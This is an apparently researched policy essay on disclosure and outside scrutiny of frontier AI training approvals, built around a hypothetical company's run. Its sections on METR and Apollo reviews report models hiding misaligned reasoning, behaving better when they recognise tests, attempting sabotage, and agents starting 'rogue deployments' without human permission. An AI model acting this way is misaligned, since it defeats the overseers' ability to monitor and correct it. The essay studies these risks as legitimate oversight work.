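A committee that approves training runs also examines evidence and then decides. Publicity seems to help with examining evidence, so Tarn could publish what the committee examined. It could also collect written votes before the chief executive speaks, so that nobody has to contradict the chief executive aloud. Publishing after a five-year delay would be of little use to outsiders, because Tarn would have trained several more generations of models by the time they read about Heron.

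### Using the internet's root key in front of witnesses

The fields discussed so far had little to keep secret when they made decisions more visible. The people who run the internet's naming system have a harder problem, because they must use a secret in front of witnesses without revealing it.

When someone types a web address, their computer looks up its numerical address in the domain name system. A forged answer could send them to a fake site, so many answers carry digital signatures. The key behind each signature is authenticated by a higher key, up to a single root key. A thief with the private half of the root key could, in principle, make forged answers look genuine. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, uses the root key at a ceremony held a few times a year. According to APNIC's *Cryptography, rituals and transparency* (2021), the ceremony usually lasts three to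 four hours.

In outline, a normal ceremony goes like this:

1. IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root, publishes a draft script. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59* invites the public to read it beforehand and watch the live broadcast, and a few observers can attend in person.
2. The ceremony administrator and an internal witness enter the safe room together, so nobody handles the equipment alone. They bring out a hardware security module, a sealed device that holds the private key and can destroy it if someone tampers with the device. The module never connects to a network.
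3. Those present compare the serial numbers on its tamper-evident bags with the record of the previous ceremony.
4. The administrator starts a computer from a published copy of its software. The participants check the copy's hash, a short code that shows whether anyone has altered it.
5. Three outside representatives provide smart cards to activate the module. According to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, there are seven cards for each module and any three are enough.
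6. The administrator loads a request listing the working keys that the root key should sign for a coming quarter. A representative of Verisign, the company that prepared the request, confirms its hash so that everyone can check it is the right one.
7. The module signs the working keys. The administrator switches it off, seals it in a new bag and returns it to the safe with the internal witness.
8. IANA publishes the record.

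IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* lists detailed records of the August 2026 ceremony: the draft script, a copy annotated during the event, footage from three cameras, the signing log, and the computer's software with its hash. It also includes a certificate that critical parts of two old modules were destroyed.

The internal witness writes down every departure from the script. In February 2020, for example, a safe's lock failed, and the ceremony had to wait several days while a locksmith drilled the safe open. For a time during the pandemic, outside representatives took part remotely and could only watch the equipment on a screen.

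The outside representatives come from the wider internet community. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), one of them describes attending the secure facility, watching the whole process and verifying that staff follow the procedures precisely. Such a witness can confirm that the seals were intact, that the software and the request matched their published codes, and that the module signed only this request during the ceremony. People who trust nobody in the room can still check the signatures with the public half of the key.

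The witnesses never see the private key. They can't look inside the module either, so they have to trust its manufacturer and the laboratories that tested it. If someone had secretly copied the key years earlier, the ceremony would look the same.

Tarn could borrow much of this. Witnesses could check the hash of a sealed approval, watch all five committee members sign or refuse to sign it, and confirm that this happened before the chips started. This would make two refusals public while keeping the approval's contents secret. But witnesses to a key ceremony know the correct result in advance, because the module should sign exactly the keys in the request. They don't have to judge whether signing is a good idea. At Tarn, the committee could follow every step of the ceremony correctly and still approve a run based on the wrong test score.

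### What carries over to AI approvals

Registration is probably the easiest of these practices to transfer, because it takes little effort and a company can do it before it knows whether the result will be embarrassing. The company would name the test, the version of the model and the score that would stop the run. The SEC's two-way oath would fit well with this, because an executive who could not swear that the company had followed the plan would have to describe the departures. The case for requiring a signature alone is much weaker.

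It would be hard to find out whether signing, publishing or witnessing AI approvals prevented harm. Researchers could study audit signatures because thousands of companies publish accounts every year. Serious AI failures are rarer, and far fewer companies train frontier models. Suppose one approval in 50 led to a serious failure without a formal procedure, and one in 100 with it. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 2,300 approvals of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the industry made 50 such decisions a year, collecting them would take more than 90 years. Regulators will therefore have to judge these procedures by intermediate results, such as how often a company's tests match its plan or how often a reviewer finds a missing score.

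The standards are also much less settled for AI safety than for accounting. An executive who swears to a set of accounts is swearing that they follow rules accountants have argued over for decades, and "safe enough to train" has no comparable rules. An executive risks little legally by signing a vague statement, because it is hard to prove false, but would run a real legal risk by swearing that a model scored below 20% on a named test with its refusals switched off.

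Even a precise statement needs people who can check it. A prosecutor who suspected false accounts in 2002 could hire accountants with no connection to the company. But for a training approval, the company that ran the tests and its rivals employ many of the people best able to judge whether those tests were sound.

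## What do security and commercial secrecy keep out of view?

A company may have good reasons not to show independent experts everything behind a training approval. Some of the records could help a thief or a hacker, and some could help a competitor. But companies and governments often withhold a whole document when only a few lines would do harm. Whether secrecy is justified depends on what disclosure would damage and on what the outsider wants to check, such as when the approval was given, who was involved, what criteria and evidence were used, or whether the training run matched the approval.

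### Seven kinds of secret

| Secret | Harm if it gets out | What it can justify hiding |
|---|---|---|
| How the company guards the weights | Someone steals the model | Evidence about security; for the match, where the chips are |
| Knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | Someone uses it | Much of the evidence; some records of the training data; rarely the criteria |
| Test questions | Developers prepare their models for the test | Evidence, but only the questions and answers |
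| Trade secrets | Rivals copy the work or change their plans | Most proof of the match; some evidence; sometimes the timing |
| Customer data | Customers lose their privacy | A small part of the evidence |
| Legal advice | Managers stop being frank with their lawyers | The advice, but not the decision or the facts |
| State secrets | Enemies learn a government's methods or weaknesses | Potentially all five |

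A model's weights are computer files, so a thief who copies them has most of what makes the model valuable. METR points out that this danger starts as soon as the weights exist, and that testing a model before release does little to reduce it. A company can therefore fairly keep secret how it guards the weights. METR also concedes that hiding a model's existence gives some protection, presumably because thieves are less likely to target a model they don't know about, but it still wants companies to publish how they decide whether to scale up.

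Dangerous knowledge can turn up in unexpected parts of an approval. Tarn approved Heron on the condition that the dataset left out research on making pathogens more dangerous. If Tarn published a list of the papers it had removed, would-be attackers would know which ones to read. It could safely publish its general rule for removing papers and let a trusted inspector see the list.

If the questions in Tarn's biology test were public, a developer could train a model to fail them while keeping the underlying skill, so a low score would no longer show that the model lacks the skill. Publishing the 20% limit and a general description of the test would not cause that problem.

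Trade secrets include a model's design, its data, the computing power behind it and its release date. They are the main obstacle to checking whether a run matched its approval, because the proof is mostly code, data and computer logs. At Tarn, an outsider could have found the restored pathogen research and the 40 extra days only in those records.

Customer data is a weaker reason to withhold records. A company may base its approval of a new run partly on how people misused its last model, but it can usually remove names or publish totals. Legal privilege is also limited. In the US it protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice, but not the underlying facts. Tarn could withhold its lawyer's memo on whether Heron complied with SB 53, but the committee's three-to-two vote would not become privileged just because the lawyer was invited to the meeting.

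### The approval is usually less sensitive than the evidence

Suppose Tarn had followed its own framework and announced on 27 February that its chief executive had approved a large pre-training run. The announcement could have included the committee's vote, the 20% limit and the version of the framework that set that limit. It would have revealed nothing about Tarn's defences to a thief or about biology to a terrorist. A rival would have learned that a run was about to start, but not how Tarn had designed the model.

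Details of an approval are sensitive in some cases. Its existence is sensitive if the model is for an intelligence agency, or if the company has not disclosed that it is building one. Thieves could use a start date to estimate roughly when there will be something worth stealing. Chief executives are already public figures, but a list of the engineers who signed could help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to approach. Criteria can be dangerous if they are too specific. For example, amateurs could learn what to work on from a biology threshold that named the exact step at which they usually fail.

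Less precise disclosure would solve most of these problems. Tarn could publish job titles and give the names to a regulator, or describe a threshold in general terms. It could also delay publishing the date, although that would make it harder for anyone to object in time.

### Who weighs the harm against the benefit?

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to assess the risks of their models throughout development, including before and during training where appropriate, and to be open with the public about how they did so. They may withhold information that would increase risk, or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share what they withhold from the public with trusted parties, such as their home governments, "as appropriate".

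Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, stresses that the clause calls for proportionality. A company has to compare the damage from disclosure with the public benefit, not just show that a fact is commercially sensitive. For example, publishing the date when Heron is expected to finish would reduce Tarn's advantage over rivals, but would also give cybersecurity agencies and schools time to prepare.

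Tarn does the weighing itself, and it would probably choose secrecy too often, because it would bear the harm from publishing while other people received most of the benefit. The clause also doesn't require Tarn to say that it has left anything out.

California's SB 53 is stricter about that. A developer may redact documents the law requires it to publish when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

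SB 53 doesn't require companies to weigh the public benefit of disclosure against the harm, so a company can redact a genuine trade secret however useful it would be to the public. But readers can see that something is missing, and a later investigation could look for the original. The redaction rule applies only to documents the law requires, which is a weakness for training approvals. If Tarn included its approval in its transparency report and blacked out a paragraph, it would have to explain the redaction, but it wouldn't have to explain leaving the whole approval unpublished.

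### What a company could share before training

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, lists eight kinds of information that a company could share before a frontier training run. He thinks sharing them would be a small burden because the company already needs the information to plan the run. For several items, he leaves whether to share them with the public or with governments to the weighing that the Seoul clause requires.

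| Information | Harm Belfield sees | Audience he proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Rivals estimate the release date and try to beat it | Public or governments, after weighing |
| Amount of computation | Rivals estimate capability and cost | Public or governments, after weighing |
| Description of the data | The company loses an advantage; copyright holders may find evidence for lawsuits | Public or governments, after weighing |
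| Expected capabilities, and whether they approach a risk threshold | Rivals estimate performance and cost | Public or governments, after weighing |
| Plan for monitoring the run | Attackers learn of weaknesses | Public, without the details that increase risk |
| Location, owner, energy source and size of the computing cluster | Rivals estimate costs; attackers learn the target | Public or governments, after weighing; only governments for details that increase risk |
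| Security measures | Attackers learn of weaknesses | A statement to the public that security is sufficient; details to governments |
| Who will test the model, with what resources and for how long | Very little, though attackers might target the testers | Public |

Belfield is right to question some of the usual reasons for secrecy. A company might want to hide the location of its cluster, but the largest clusters are increasingly obvious, and satellite images can show gas turbines or a connection to a power plant. He also notes that disclosing information to the public or a government should not raise the competition-law concerns that could arise if companies exchanged commercial secrets privately.

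The items are more useful together because outsiders can check them against each other. Heron's 3 × 10²⁶ operations, spread over 100,000 chips and 90 days, come to about 390 trillion operations per chip per second, or about 40% of the maximum speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. That is plausible for a large run. If Tarn had declared the same chips and dates but only 10²⁶ operations, the chips would have averaged about 13% of maximum speed, and a regulator might have asked what else they were doing during that time. Belfield would also compare these numbers with the size of the dataset and the capabilities the company expects.

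A company could share all eight items on the list without revealing who authorised the run, how a committee voted or whether anyone objected. Most of these facts would be little help to a rival or an attacker, so it is odd that the list omits them.

### When the government keeps the secret

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

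The order also called for a voluntary framework. Developers could ask whether a model still in development was covered, then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer would choose those partners together. The order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing. The framework was not a training approval either, because the review concerned release.

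The order classified the testing process but didn't require the framework to be secret. The confidentiality it promised developers applied to the models they handed over, not to the rules for handing them over.

The government restricted two companies' models before the framework was ready. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and complying meant disabling both models for every customer. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around the models' safeguards.

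An official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. But the government didn't publish the order, the reason for it or its legal basis, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The most likely basis was an export-control law that lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence. The department had often sent such letters to chip companies, but never one this broad.

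According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices then asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, the first time the government had made such a request before a model's release. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that around 20 companies had initial access. Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026).

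OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it had agreed to the limits as a short-term step and did not want them to become the long-term default. News came out on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

The public therefore knew roughly when the government had cleared GPT-5.6 and which offices had asked for the restrictions. It didn't know which official had made the decision, what standard the model had met or what evidence showed that it had. Much of what it did know came from the companies and leaks.

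The administration finished the framework around its deadline of 1 August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that an official confirmed this but gave no details. The White House then discussed the framework with technology companies and planned to give the details only to those taking part. ABC Color's *La Casa Blanca planea mantener en secreto su marco sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026), a Paraguayan newspaper's account of reporting by Axios, attributed this secrecy partly to the classified testing.

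### How much of the review has to be classified?

The case for secrecy is strongest for the tests. A serious test of hacking skill might use flaws in real software that nobody has fixed yet, or reveal which methods of attack the NSA considers most promising. The Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that early access gives the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, for both attack and defence, and that it would want to keep this advantage private. The columnist also suspected that there was little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify an AI model as safe.

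Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* made a similar point in June. Its author, Dean Ball, is a former White House AI adviser who noted that he was not speaking for OpenAI. He thought the government's security concerns were serious, but argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model cleared. This is a strong reason to publish at least the outline of a standard, because if everything is classified, outsiders can't tell whether a standard exists.

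In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable and that some technical details should be classified. She points out that export rules have long combined public thresholds with secret assessments. The government has published the encryption key length or computer performance that triggers the rules, so companies know when the rules apply, but it has not revealed how it assesses the technology.

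The comparison isn't perfect, because a model's measured hacking ability depends on the test and on the tools the model has, while anyone can measure the length of a key. But the government could publish a threshold defined in words rather than numbers, as OpenAI does for Critical cyber capabilities, and keep the test questions classified.

De Mooy also wants firm deadlines. The order allows "up to 30 days", but outsiders do not know when the period starts, what justifies an extension or what happens when it ends. She would let the company release the model at that point unless the government named a legal power to stop it and gave its reasons. An enemy would gain very little from knowing these rules.

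Outcomes are more sensitive. If the government announced that it had restricted a model because of its hacking ability, thieves would know which model to steal. But the public is likely to notice when a company withdraws a product, as Anthropic's customers did during a shutdown that De Mooy says lasted nineteen days. She would classify the technical findings and publish yearly statistics on how many models the government had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. The government should also announce any restriction promptly and state its basis. This balance between secrecy and disclosure seems reasonable, perhaps with a short delay before announcing restrictions on models that the public doesn't yet know about.

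Secrecy also affects companies unequally. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had previewed the framework with selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. The coalition led by ARI and the Center for Democracy and Technology argued in its September letter that this could entrench the largest laboratories. The signatories accepted that parts of the framework might have to stay confidential, but not its standards, requirements or structure.

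Some of the developers left out may not need to take part. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the plan would not cover such models. But a small developer can't read the exemption to check whether it applies.

Unpublished rules also make favouritism hard to detect. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes a hypothetical administration that gives one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other. The think tank often criticises Trump and offers no evidence that this has happened. Still, published criteria for choosing trusted partners would make such a decision much harder to defend.

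Some secrets could be shared with more people without becoming public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director has authority both to set the threshold and to decide which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities, should assess the evaluations, while government agencies would still make the final decision. It also recommends public criteria for trusted partners. Using these centres would take time and money, but their assessors could see classified evidence that journalists can't.

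Giving secrets to a government instead of the public is still risky. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that attackers could target federal systems that hold sensitive details about models. A government should therefore collect only what it needs for a review, and inspecting some evidence at the company may be safer than taking a copy.

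### Where the framework stands in December 2026

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered, who had access to it or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis.

The White House had apparently still not published the framework by early December. Its statement on the 3 December meeting with the signatories of the White House Accord, as summarised by Reuters, gave no release date. A new government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring. The framework might be published then, but nobody has promised that.

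Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had stopped publishing its research. The public therefore has neither the rules for reviewing models nor the reports that might have shown how government experts evaluate them.

### Does disclosure reward companies for not looking?

A company that has to publish the dangers it finds may look for fewer of them. Suppose Tarn thinks there is a 30% chance that another test will show that its current model is over the limit, and that publishing this result would delay Heron and cost $50 million. Running the test then has an expected cost of $15 million plus the testers' pay, while skipping it costs nothing.

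Recent events may have strengthened this incentive. The Center for American Progress traces the June executive order to Anthropic's announcement in April that Mythos had powerful hacking abilities. Anthropic then became the first company to have its models withdrawn under the government's new approach. As Just Security noted, nobody outside knew why the government had singled out the company, and some people suspected an earlier dispute with the Department of War, so the withdrawal doesn't show that the government punished Anthropic for being open. But a rival that watched this might reasonably conclude that it was safer to say less.

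The better response is to make companies disclose how hard they looked, as well as what they found. Belfield's last item would do this by requiring a company to say before training who would test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks. If Tarn also had to name its tests in advance, and a missing result counted as a failure, skipping the test would cost it the full $50 million.

This works only for dangers that somebody thought to list. An engineer who finds an unexpected problem may still be under pressure to leave it out of the report. A company might be more willing to report such problems if it could tell a regulator in confidence and had time to fix them before publication. But the regulator would have to act on what it heard, or confidential reporting would become another way to hide problems.

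### Do announced training plans speed up rivals?

Belfield acknowledges that competitors might change their plans to beat a published date. If Tarn announced a 90-day run starting on 2 March, its decision would be easier to observe, but a rival would also know that Heron should finish around the end of May. The rival might then cut a month of safety testing from its own model to release it first, which would make that model more dangerous.

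*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, offers some theoretical support for this worry. In their model of a race, each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and the danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team has a strong reason to take a risk if it knows it is slightly behind, but may be less willing to if it doesn't know its position.

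However, the model assumes that one team wins everything and that the teams can't make agreements. Real companies may also race because they overestimate their rivals' progress, in which case an accurate announcement could calm them. And a rival that learned Tarn had refused to approve a run would have less reason to hurry. It is hard to know which effect is larger, and it probably depends on how close the companies are.

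The risk comes mainly from details about the size and schedule of a run. Tarn could give those details to a regulator before training and publish them once the run had ended. On 27 February it could still announce that it had approved a large run, who had signed, how the committee had voted and which limit it had applied. A rival would learn that Tarn was training something, which the rival had probably assumed, but not when to expect the result.

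## Can outside examiners look on the public's behalf?

Investors rely on an auditor to read a company's bank records and publish a short opinion on whether its accounts are honest. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to do much the same for frontier AI.

The public would then get the examiners' conclusion instead of the evidence. To judge how much to trust it, people need to know how much the company showed the examiners, and whether the examiners were free to complain if they were shown too little.

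Examiners started from a weak position. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had only tried out informal procedures with AI companies and had no formal arrangements or access commitments yet. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) reported in January that evaluators still often had limited model access, limited information and little time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

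### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors check a company's claims and compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. If a company's safety framework named the person who must approve a training run, an auditor could check whether that person had approved it.

Some audits can establish much more than others, so the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The last column of the table applies them to Tarn's training run, Heron.

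| Level | Status in January 2026 | What the auditor can conclude | What that might mean for Heron's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Best existing practice; proposed baseline for frontier AI | Mainly how a particular system behaves, relying heavily on the company's information | The approval is consistent with the papers Tarn supplied |
| AAL-2 | Proposed near-term goal for the leading companies | Risks across the company, with less reliance on its statements | Minutes and interviews reveal the three-to-two vote and the unpublished 40% limit |
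| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible | The full range of systems, processes and risks, taking less on trust | Independent checks of the data and chips show that the run broke its terms |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | The same, with significant deception by the company ruled out | Tarn did not forge the file or hide a second run |

Current methods are better at finding carelessness than deliberate deception. An AAL-2 audit would still rely partly on Tarn's own files and staff, so it would be much less likely to find these things if Tarn had set out to deceive the auditor.

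Brundage and colleagues also want every audit to state the conditions under which its findings hold, and to lapse when those conditions are no longer met. If an auditor had approved Heron's dataset in March, that approval should have lapsed in the sixth week, when an engineer restored the pathogen research. Someone would have had to notice the change, so the proposal adds automated monitoring and extra reviews after major changes.

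The paper's many contributors include staff at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, evaluation groups that have since signed agreements with AI companies. These groups stand to gain from more auditing, although the paper recommends a body to audit the auditors and take away their accreditation for poor work.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's work since 2025 gives a good idea of what outside examiners can do. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that two models already in use, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by its own stress-testing team and sample data from its tests. It also shared the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 had not passed a danger threshold in its safety framework,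 which is close to the evidence a company would use for a sign-off.

METR interviewed key staff and asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions on which METR expected to base its conclusion. METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without writing it down, in which case Anthropic's tests might not reveal it. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of the issues in the draft.

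Anthropic chose the redactions but asked METR to comment on them publicly. METR found them small and justified, since they mostly covered how Anthropic filters data and trains its models. It recommended that Anthropic summarize the removed evidence on how far Opus 4 had advanced beyond an earlier model. Anthropic's final report at least told readers what kind of evidence METR had seen. But METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist, and it acknowledged that its practices at the time would not be robust against a developer trying to game the review.

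In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to the unredacted text. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it had more doubts than before. It was mainly concerned that the model might recognise a test and behave better during it. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

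METR said it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence about the model, but it wasn't available to anyone deciding whether to release the model. An examiner can therefore agree with a company's conclusion without settling whether the company had good enough grounds when it acted.

METR's next review made that distinction explicit. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) found in May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, but the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and the summary counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion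 if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests.

An outsider would have had little chance of catching the miscounted answer without seeing the survey results. The error was small, but it resembles Tarn's larger one, in which a committee was reassured by the absence of a bad test score.

METR had no specific redactions to comment on this time, but the public still could not see all the evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and the survey, none of which was fully public, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

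For both 2026 reports, METR published its review of the text it first received alongside a review of the corrected text, so readers can see which faults Anthropic fixed only after an outsider pointed them out. METR also published an unfavourable verdict in May, so Anthropic either could not block it or chose not to.

### One report on four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but could not make it hard to shut down.

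In this examination, METR assessed the companies at a set time, whether or not they were releasing anything, and made its own argument instead of reviewing theirs. The companies had no right to approve the final report, although some had required METR to submit earlier evaluations for approval.

The companies still had considerable influence. Any company could leave without the public finding out if it did so before approving the use of its non-public information. Readers know that four companies stayed to the end, but not whether a fifth dropped out. Companies could also redact or anonymise their own information, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the missing material mattered a lot to its conclusions.

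METR was unusually frank that it depends on good working relationships with the companies and that this had affected its judgement about which redactions to contest. It also said that it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and had tried not to invite comparisons between companies, but it stood by its conclusions. The report is little help in identifying the most careless company, which a regulator would probably want to know.

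### The November 2026 assessment

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the clearest example of access improving faster than the freedom to publish. METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed employees and received internal figures on training, computing power and the test scores of unreleased models, as well as Anthropic's forecasts for future models.

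The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports an estimate, based on benchmark scores, that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause and attributed most of the speed-up to AI.

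Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on removed material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In its summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

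Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

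This is one of the better arguments for secrecy, because a rival would want a list of what speeds up AI research. But secrecy leaves readers with the opinion of a single group whose members were unsure. METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR's team had some internal disagreements. A second group with the same access could have assessed the evidence separately. If both had reached roughly the same figure, the public would have had more reason to believe it, and Anthropic would not have had to publish anything more.

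The assessment also bore on a decision under Anthropic's own rules. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in its share filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. McCandlish had already promised an account of where the company stood, so METR may not have changed the outcome. Still, outsiders could compare Anthropic's ruling about itself with the opinion of people who had seen much of the same evidence.

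### Terms for embedded evaluators

That assessment began before the embedded-evaluator arrangements that now get most of the attention. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access to its internal systems and staff. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised such evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow.

The negotiations were difficult. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. According to CNA, Anthropic had since become more open, and on 15 October it described three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on those terms. Evaluators in the middle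 tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, has similar publication rights and nearly as much access as an employee.

OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November. Its agreement with Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is the easiest to compare with METR's agreement with Anthropic because each involves six people. The table draws on CNA's report, two UA.News articles (*Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* and *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*), and the OpenAI and Apollo announcements that Zvi quotes.

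| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Amodei promised permanent access | Four months |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about whether models work against their developers |
| Access to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest people |
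| What the company holds back | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Information it withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Publication | No veto for Anthropic | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions |
| Redaction | Narrow categories; METR can publicly dispute a redaction | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |
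| The company's own sign-off rules | METR can examine them as part of Anthropic's practices | Outside the four claims |

Apollo's four claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will see training data, saved copies of unfinished models and records of flagged behaviour.

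Under the agreement, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose Tarn had the same agreement, and a tester told Apollo about the score of 31%. Apollo could publish the score only if Tarn confirmed it or Apollo found it in the records. If Tarn refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions. The rule protects a company against gossip and honest mistakes, but it also lets the company keep its employees' testimony out of the report when Apollo can't establish it independently.

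METR's agreement with OpenAI is the most relevant of the four to training approvals because it concerns a training run. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed scope, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is narrower than METR had proposed. A second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring still depended on the two sides agreeing on its scope.

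Transluce has about six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI and Transluce plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results inform decisions to release models. That would come closer to examining a sign-off than anything else in OpenAI's plan, though it concerns releases rather than training.

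Goodfire studies how models work internally. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Zvi thought this looked much like contract work and noted a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it hardly seems to be examining them on the public's behalf.

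Critics say these agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Zvi points out that they are short pilots, that the assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article describes match those in the companies' announcements.

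OpenAI says it gives each assessor what its evaluation needs, and that it must balance deep access against security and confidentiality. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI calls this a first phase and links it to its commitments under the White House Accord. Nathan Calvin considered METR's assignment extremely narrow but thought the four agreements were a reasonable first step.

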